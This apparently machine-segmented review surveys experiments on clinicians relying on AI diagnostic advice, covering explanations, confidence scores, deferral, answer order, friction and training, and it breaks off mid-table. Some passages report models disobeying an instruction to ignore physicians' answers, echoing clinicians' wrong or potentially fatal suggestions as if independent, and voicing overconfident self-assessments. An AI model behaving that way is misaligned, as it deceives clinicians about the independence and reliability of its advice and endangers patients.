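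The researchers also report ranges for how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, covering cases in which its explanation was correct and cases in which it wasn't.

| Format | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but this seems true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who got a short answer with hardly any reasoning matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses just as rarely. Compared with the short answer, the longer reasoning seems to have led radiologists to accept more of the correct diagnoses.

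The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the steps. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained an error, 94% of their diagnoses matched it, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. They may have known the diagnosis was right and not cared about the mistake, or they may not have read the reasoning closely.

The result for the list counts against having an AI set out the competing diagnoses, an idea that Fok and Weld's maze example supports. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. This may be right, but the list was wrong on different cases from the other formats, and its wrong first choices may just have been more tempting. It also included an open argument for its first choice. The experiment is a good reason to avoid a ranked list that reads like a verdict, but it didn't test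 a display that presents the best evidence for each diagnosis without ranking them.

### The clinicians who got worse

An explanation can help clinicians on average but harm some of them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged the same 65 images three times, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation came from a prototype model and showed matching parts of older images.

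The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. Chance could easily explain the second drop, and so could practice, because the participants were seeing the images for the third time. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy its estimates.

Six participants improved with the explanation and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The share of images for which one participant's estimate was within the AI's range rose from 49% to 98% with the explanation. For another, it dropped from 97% to 69%. That participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. A third agreed with the AI every time, with or without explanations, and wrote that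 proof of its accuracy would be enough.

Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (a correlation of 0.74). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would. A hospital therefore couldn't have picked out in advance the people whom explanations would help, though it might let clinicians turn explanations off and then compare their results. Nicolson and colleagues would rather look for formats that affect clinicians more uniformly, for instance by tying explanations to diagnostic guidelines. With ten participants, the study is too small to show which approach is better.

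The task probably made the explanations harder to use. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. None of these participants had been trained to judge age by eye, so they lacked the skill needed to check the AI using explanations based on visual resemblance. One participant pointed out that the matching parts sometimes came from a different side of the skull.

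Explanations were more successful with dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, compared 76 dermatologists' results with a plain AI and with one that gave explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with the plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists got worse, while 34 improved and 22 stayed the same. The 2.8-point gain is worthwhile if the explanations are quick to read, but we can't tell from it whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's mistakes or accepted more of its correct answers.

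### When the outcome is trust

Some experiments mainly measure how clinicians feel about the AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. If accuracy didn't improve, the explanations may have made clinicians more confident in wrong diagnoses.

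The sonographers' trust moved in the opposite direction. Their average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale once they saw explanations, though the change just missed statistical significance. Over the whole study, their willingness to use such a program in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5. Yet their reliance on it barely changed, and their estimates were much better with it than without. Less trust was the wrong change for this group, because in the last round they failed to move towards a more accurate AI about twice as often as they moved towards a less accurate one.

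In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 worked through 315 written cases with images and could search the literature, use clinical calculators and analyse images. The explanation shown to physicians was o3's reasoning and the results of each search or calculation. For comparison, the researchers ran o3 without these tools and also ran GPT-4o, an older model that answered without reasoning.

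Three physicians reviewed the cases without knowing which model was which. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. When they ranked the final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, they put that version first in 49% of cases, o3 without tools in 32% and GPT-4o in 19%.

One case shows why such a record is appealing. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma came to the emergency department with a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it flagged the asthma, looked up the guidelines, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can check that reasoning in a minute by opening the guideline.

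But the version with tools also had the better answer, so physicians may have preferred it because it was right, even if they had seen none of the searches. Separating the two explanations would require giving two groups of physicians the same final answer and showing the record to only one group.

The rankings also don't measure how much physicians would rely on the AI. Yan and colleagues count ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, and report that it happened. But the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first, so if all three were wrong, any choice would count as over-reliance, even if the physicians would never have followed any of the answers in practice.

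### Whether explanations helped clinicians reject wrong answers

An earlier experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation separately for right and wrong advice. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong on two. Half of the explanations were boxes drawn around the suspicious area, and the others showed a typical X-ray of the disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were accurate 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were accurate 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

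Physicians who saw boxes also decided faster, and they tended to accept the advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong. They didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the boxes' influence. Their overall accuracy was about 75.5%, practically the same as the 75% they would have got by always accepting the advice. Everyone in the experiment saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

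The table compares explanations in the experiments that analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately. The figures are differences in accuracy in percentage points, except where the table gives shares of matching diagnoses.

| Who, and what the researchers compared | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians: written reasons against prediction alone | −10 | +3 | −8 |
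| Lay people: written reasons against prediction alone | +5 | −6 | +3 |
| Radiologists: step-by-step reasoning against short answer | Matched it 91–94% of the time, against 81–90% | Matched it 30% of the time, against 25–31% | +7 |
| Physicians reading chest X-rays: boxes against typical X-rays | +7.5 | −2.5 | about +5 |

Explanations did not clearly help people reject wrong answers in any of these comparisons. When the AI was wrong, the primary care physicians did 3 points better with written reasons, but that difference is well within chance. When an explanation raised overall accuracy, it was mainly because people accepted more correct advice.

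Explanations that persuade clinicians to accept advice are still valuable when the AI outperforms its users, because teams lose most of their potential accuracy by ignoring correct advice. If boxes around a shadow lead radiologists to accept good advice more often and do little harm when the advice is bad, patients benefit. But the hospital should treat such an explanation as a means of persuasion, not as a safeguard against the AI's errors or a reason to leave the final say with the clinician.

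Expertise explains some of the disagreement between the studies, but experts did not simply ignore explanations. Written reasons helped lay people most and primary care physicians least, which fits the idea that people who know less are easier to persuade. But the radiologists, who were more expert than either group and had nearly 14 years' experience on average, did best with long written reasons. In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes helped radiologists when the AI's stated confidence was low and helped other physicians when it was high.

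The material available to the clinicians probably matters at least as much. The radiologists had written case histories, so they could check GPT-4's reasoning against facts such as how long the woman's eye had been blind. The primary care physicians could check a rationale only against a photograph, and they were poor at judging skin conditions. The dermatologists benefited from explanations designed to resemble their own, using features they look for every day, while the sonographers were given an unfamiliar kind of comparison.

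Most of the explanations in these experiments also looked much the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of links to earlier X-rays or statements of missing data.

Most of these experiments were also too small to detect a modest improvement in rejecting wrong answers. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong answers with a plain prediction and 20% with an explanation. Researchers would need about 290 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every reading counts as independent. If each clinician saw two wrong answers, that would take 145 clinicians per display, but Xu and colleagues had only about 38 physicians per display.

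Researchers could make the AI wrong more often, but clinicians who notice it failing half the time will probably trust it less than they would trust the real one. Having each clinician read more cases would be better. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, 29 clinicians reading 100 cases each would see 290 wrong answers in total. The study would need somewhat more, because one clinician's readings tend to resemble each other. That is a lot of reading for one hospital, but several hospitals that use the same system could share it.

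## Showing confidence and deciding when the advice appears

A confidence score is meant to look different when the AI is likely to be wrong, which most of the explanations in those experiments did not. In the running example, the AI is right in 69% of its disagreements with clinicians. In the deferral example, it was right on 96% of the 800 cases with high scores and 66% of the 200 with low ones, while clinicians were right on 80% of both. If their errors are independent, the AI is right in 86% of the disagreements over high-scoring cases and only 33% of those over low-scoring ones. A clinician who follows the AI on high-scoring cases and keeps her own answer on low-scoring ones gets 928 cases right, the same as if the hospital had passed her the low-scoring cases to decide. She can do this without special insight into any patient, provided the scores accurately reflect how likely the AI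 is to be right.

### Checking and repairing the score

To check calibration, a hospital sorts past cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share the AI got right.

| Average score | Cases | AI right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 768 | 96% | 2 points |
| 90% | 120 | 84 | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 60% | 20 points |

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error, by weighting each gap by its group's share of the cases. For this table it is 0.80 × 2 + 0.12 × 20 + 0.08 × 20 = 5.6 points. This number doesn't show that most of the error is in the cases where the score matters most. A clinician who is right 80% of the time and sees a score of 90% will sensibly defer to the AI, although she would do better than it on those cases. If she defers in the lowest group too, the total is 900 instead of 928.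 A hospital should therefore ask the vendor for the whole table.

*MedJev* (2026) reports a similar average error, 6.2 points over 36,286 test cases, for a model that reads medical images. The model was right on 62% of all cases, and on 93% of cases within the 14% it was most confident about. Its confidence scores clearly help identify the cases it is likely to get right, but a hospital that wanted 93% accuracy from it would have to send the other 86% of cases to a clinician.

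Small groups make the check imprecise. With 48 right out of 80, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 70%.

The simplest correction is to look up each score in the table, so that the screen shows 70% whenever the program produces 90%. Another common method divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to fit local cases. With a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 3 to 1 (75%). This method needs fewer cases because it estimates only one number, but it applies the same rule to every score. Whichever method the hospital uses, it should test the corrected scores on cases that it didn't use to make the correction.

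Scores for a disease can also go wrong because the disease is rarer than it was in the training data. If 10% of the patients in the training data had it and 2% of the hospital's patients do, the odds should fall by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. A risk of 50% becomes about 16%. (This assumes that the disease looks the same in both places.)

Some displayed confidence percentages aren't the probability that the AI is right. The program in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) showed readers |2p − 1|, where p is its estimated probability of disease. If p was 75%, the screen showed 50%, which a doctor could easily mistake for a 50% chance of being right.

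### Confidence from a language model

An ordinary image classifier calculates a probability for each possible diagnosis. A language model usually writes its confidence as text, and *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* warns that this text can sound confident when the model's underlying probabilities indicate uncertainty.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was right on 91.1% of questions, with an average calibration error of 6.3 points. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate (90.4%), but its error was 9.4 points because it was overconfident. The error also varied between specialties, from 4.1 points for skin disease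 to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this variation is noise, because with 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that rated every answer at 90 would show a gap of about 2.4 points on average. But a hospital shouldn't assume that confidence scores it has checked in dermatology will be as reliable in another department.

Newer models have since replaced these, but the method still applies. It also shows when recalibrating a score cannot make it useful. One condition of a breast pathology test in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* masked information from the models. They reported an average confidence of 67.6 but were right about half the time, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. Relabelling every score as 50% would calibrate the scores, but they still wouldn't help a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones. Another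 approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. In an earlier study that the paper cites, such methods scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 68% to 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

People also disagree about what words such as "probably" mean. Percentages can be ambiguous too. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that earlier researchers had treated 75% as high confidence in one experiment and medium in another. In their own study, 184 members of the public answered 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot test had been right on about a quarter. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high for right, low for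 wrong), but by only 2 when the labels were reversed.

This shows that people act on confidence labels, but it exaggerates what calibration can achieve, because real confidence scores can't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated AI is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it scores at 90%, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

### How clinicians use the scores

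There is little direct evidence from clinicians. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study had no comparison group without the score, so we cannot tell whether the score reduced that number.

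*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarising a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, describes a larger experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but using it didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that, in the cases left to clinicians, they should see the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

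That works only if clinicians know when they are likely to be wrong. If they feel sure in disagreements where the AI is right, they can end up less accurate than the AI alone, like the clinician in the earlier example who picked her 65 overrides at random. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy tended to gain more from using it. A hospital can check a clinician's confidence with the same kind of table used to check the AI's.

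### Lists of diagnoses and "I cannot judge this case"

The AI can show every diagnosis it can't rule out, instead of one diagnosis with a score. Conformal prediction is a way to decide how long the list should be. The hospital takes 1,000 past cases and looks up the score the AI gave the correct diagnosis in each. Suppose the score was at least 4% in 950 of them. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that scores 4% or more, and such lists will contain the correct one for about 95% of similar patients. The list might have one diagnosis in a clear case and five in a difficult one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a list that narrows the possibilities to diseases B and D.

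The 95% is an average over patients, so the lists could contain the correct diagnosis for 784 of 800 easy cases but only 166 of 200 hard ones (83%). A doctor who reads "95%" beside a hard case would then be too confident. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that nobody has a clear account of how these lists affect decisions compared with other displays. The ranked list of five that did poorly with radiologists isn't a fair test of them, since it was always the same length and came with no guarantee.

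An AI can withhold its answer when its confidence is very low. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) suggests hiding advice below a confidence threshold, so that clinicians spend less time checking bad suggestions. Most simulations of this arrangement assume that clinicians who see no advice decide as they would without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians.

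The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician had three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the predictions that the second group did not see.

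| | No AI | Prediction shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The message prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians seem to have read it as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and profession. A flag that names what the clinician has to check, such as "pneumonia not assessed", might work better.

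This matters for any plan to give clinicians the cases the AI is unsure about. Overall accuracy with the message was 7 points lower than without AI, though the drop could be due to chance. If clinicians in the running example lost 7 points on the 200 low-scoring cases, they would get 146 right instead of 160. Giving them those cases would then gain 14 right answers over the AI alone, instead of 28. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose what to hide, which gave the program an advantage that no real one has.

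Language models rarely decline to answer without such a rule. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a model declined in only 5 of the 38 cases where reviewers thought a clinician would have. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* described the usual experience: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes two alternatives to answering: asking for more information and handing the case to a clinician. Asking is better when a patient's blood results are still missing.

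### Who answers first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared AI-first and human-first designs with 70 American physicians, nearly all internists. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the human-first group, they answered with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, and then pasted in the case together with their answers. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a table that compared the two opinions and criticised each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. (The AI-first group could ask for the same comparison.)

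| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI (human-first group) | 75% |
| Human-first, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both designs clearly helped. The 3-point difference between them could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of human-first to 8 points in favour of AI-first. AI-first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. But the AI-first physicians never answered without AI, so nobody knows whether they were as good as the human-first physicians to begin with. The score for AI alone comes from only 30 answers and wasn't significantly higher than either group's.

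Physicians in the human-first group took 688 seconds per case and those in the AI-first group took 631, a difference that could also be due to chance. Six physicians in the human-first group hadn't followed the instructions, and without them the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Over 1,000 cases, a 92-second gap would add up to about 26 hours.

The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the cases. The AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI was instructed to ignore the physician's answers, but it evidently didn't. It could therefore repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis in what looked like an independent second opinion.

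A follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When given a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one, GPT-4o included the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often than it did alone. The drop was 10.4 points for GPT-5 without reasoning, 1.7 to 4.4 points for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that reviewers thought could lead to a death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

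Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested. Lopez and colleagues also ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of runs. As a result, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated fell from 32% to 5%. More simply, the software can run the AI on the record before the physician types anything, store its answer and reveal it afterwards, which keeps both opinions independent.

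### What committing first protects

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has at least considered the patient without its influence. This also gives the hospital a record of her own judgment, which it needs to tell whether she relied on the AI or happened to agree with it. But people tend to defend an answer they have given. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first and then saw the output of an AI that the researchers described as about 76% accurate. The participants' final accuracy was 49.8%, and each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of switching by 42%.

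*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar result. Its 46 physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing a language model's answers. They switched 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong. Committing to an answer first therefore did not protect them much. When the model disagreed, they were 1.8 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, less than the 2.25 that the running example requires.

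An AI that agrees with clinicians can also make them more committed to their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms before seeing the AI's output, then changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Some of these changes may have come just from looking at the mammograms a second time.

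Suppose answering before they see the AI's advice makes clinicians in the running example keep their own answer in an extra 10% of disagreements, whether or not they are right. They keep 8 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, a net loss of 10 right answers. With an AI that is right on 97% of cases, they keep about 2 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones, a net loss of 17. If the clinicians' and the AI's accuracies in the running example were swapped, the same change would produce a net gain of 10.

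There is little evidence yet that accuracy depends much on whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer, and Xu and colleagues found none either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult hormone cases and an AI whose first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of them, against 35% for junior specialists. Five junior specialists who answered before seeing the AI's advice corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses and finished with 48% to 56% accuracy. Three others who had the AI from the start scored 45% to 60%. Surprisingly, those who answered first agreed with the AI more closely in the end. The groups were tiny and not randomised, so this only weakly suggests that clinicians who see the AI's advice first don't necessarily copy it.

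Showing the advice before clinicians answer looks like the better default when the AI is clearly more accurate than they are, because it is probably faster and no trial here shows that it reduces accuracy. In a random sample of cases, the hospital can still require clinicians to answer before they see the advice, to keep measuring how they rely on it.

### Adding friction

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to slow down hasty decisions. Members of the public chose healthier ingredients for meals, and had to either decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they liked the most effective designs least. The experiment addressed over-reliance, which is a smaller problem than under-reliance when the AI is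 more accurate than the person using it.

A measure can reduce or increase wrongful overrides, depending on which decision it slows. Suppose clinicians in the running example keep their own answer in half of the disagreements, which means 40 good overrides and 90 bad ones. If the software requires a reason for each override, and clinicians give up a quarter of their overrides at random to avoid typing, they lose 10 good overrides and avoid about 22 bad ones, a net gain of about 12 correct answers. If it instead requires a reason for accepting the AI's answer, and clinicians keep a quarter of their own answers that they would otherwise have given up, the result is a net loss of about 12.

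Confidence scores can limit when the software asks clinicians for a reason. If it asks only when they override a high-scoring answer, it asks about 90 times instead of 130, and the net gain rises to 16. The reasons are also useful in themselves, though a specific one such as "treated for tuberculosis in 1998, not in the record" is much more useful than "clinical judgment".

A delay slows every decision, right or wrong. Thirty seconds per case adds more than eight hours over 1,000 cases, and there is little reason to expect clinicians to use that time to think about the patient. Prompts to look for contrary evidence are more promising if they cover the clinician's answer as well as the AI's. The comparison table in Everett and colleagues' trial did roughly this. After seeing the AI's analysis and the table, human-first physicians improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and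 did worse in 12. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 had found no significant benefit. But the physicians in the newer trial had more experience with such models and always pasted in the whole case, so the table may explain only part of the improvement.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the best recent test of friction, used a warning light. In the trial, 72 physicians received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had trained in using AI, for at least 10 hours according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

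Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a traffic light for each case and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100% and orange in between. Physicians who saw both the light and the accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

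That is a worthwhile gain for such a simple measure, but it is an average over good and bad advice, so we can't tell whether the light reduced wrongful acceptance, wrongful overrides or both. The registered outcomes don't include time. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, which favoured caution. Suppose the light stops clinicians from accepting 20% of wrong answers and makes them reject an extra 5% of right ones. In 1,000 cases with half the advice wrong, that prevents 100 errors and causes 25, a gain of 7.5 points. If the AI were right in 90% of cases, the light would prevent 20 errors and cause 45.

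Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes itself, since models can share blind spots. The cutoff for red is too high for an AI that outperforms its users. If the AI is right in 90% of cases overall, a rating of 85% turns the light red, even though a clinician who is right 80% of the time should probably still follow the advice. It would make more sense to turn the light red when the AI's chance of being right falls below the clinician's.

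## Training clinicians and monitoring how they rely on the AI

Clinicians come to training with opinions about AI, and those opinions seem to be changing. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated an AI's consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought the advice came from. Earlier studies found more suspicion. In two of those reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when researchers told them it came from a person.

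A doctor who follows an AI's advice as often as a specialist's is well calibrated only if the two are equally accurate. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the specialist in 80%, the doctor is trusting the AI too little or the specialist too much.

### What to teach

Training should start with the hospital's own figures, broken down by type of case. A clinician who hears only that the AI is "90% accurate" will trust it too much where it does badly, as with the over-85s in the earlier example. She also needs to know how often the AI is right when they disagree, which is 69% of the time in the running example. Few would guess this, because a doctor who is right four times out of five expects to be right in most disagreements.

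The hospital should next list the AI's known failures, such as poor performance on a particular scanner, and the information it never receives, such as scans from other hospitals.

Then clinicians need practice cases in which they answer, see the AI's output, decide, and learn the truth. Random cases are inefficient because few contain AI errors. If the AI is 90% accurate, 20 random cases contain two errors on average, and there is a 12% chance that they contain none. It is better to draw the cases from disagreements between clinicians and the AI in the hospital's own comparison, keeping the proportion in which each was right. A set of 26 would have 18 in which the AI was right and 8 in which the clinician was. Making half of the practice cases AI errors would teach clinicians to expect far too many. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar structure,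 in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

### What training and feedback achieved

There is little evidence that teaching clinicians about AI improves how they use it. The scoping review of factors found one study in which education did not change clinicians' trust and another in which showing them the AI's performance figures raised it. Clinicians who knew more about AI performed no better than those who knew less, and sometimes performed worse.

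Asking clinicians to judge whether the AI is right doesn't help much if they have no good way to tell. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. These ten got 41.5% of the diagnoses right and the other ten got 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

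The physicians correctly judged 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis but only 36 of the 100 that didn't. Nobody told them which judgments were wrong, so the exercise couldn't correct them. Their own diagnosis was right 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues take this to mean that calibration contributes to accuracy. But a physician who has already worked out the diagnosis can easily check whether it is on the list, so accurate diagnosis may instead have led to better calibration.

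These physicians doubted 36% of the wrong lists and 13% of the right ones, which is useful when half of the lists are wrong. If the AI were right in 900 of 1,000 cases, physicians doubting it at the same rates would doubt 36 wrong answers and 117 right ones, so about three-quarters of their doubts would be mistaken.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested ways of introducing an AI to 418 members of the British public, who then judged its assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones, and some saw both. One group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the AI's answer a lot. Only this last introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. Which 15 cases people saw mattered considerably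 more than how the researchers introduced the AI. People's calibration also didn't improve steadily over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, since the researchers never showed them the correct diagnoses.

Feedback after every case is not always enough either. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians learned after each decision whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points accordingly, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Over 21 cases, their trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale, and only in one of the two sets of cases. The experiment had no group without feedback, so the feedback may have helped somewhat. But clinicians mostly learned from it that this AI was often wrong, and they still had to work out which of its next answers to reject.

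The physicians with the longest training also followed errors planted in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the team that tested the traffic light, enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals to the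 muscles. The AI suggested the nerve disease ALS instead and cited a muscle test that the case did not include.

All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course. Those who received sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of each group had consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice did no harm on the other three cases, it lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases where it appeared. This is clear evidence that the course doesn't make physicians immune to bad advice. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

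The same course may have helped physicians use good advice. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports another trial by the team, in which 58 physicians with 20 hours of training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points. The physicians, cases and model all differed between these trials, so training is only one possible reason for the larger gain.

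### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong if they saw every patient's outcome. The 223 physicians, recruited online, averaged more than ten years' experience. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

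The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

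| | Gave the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
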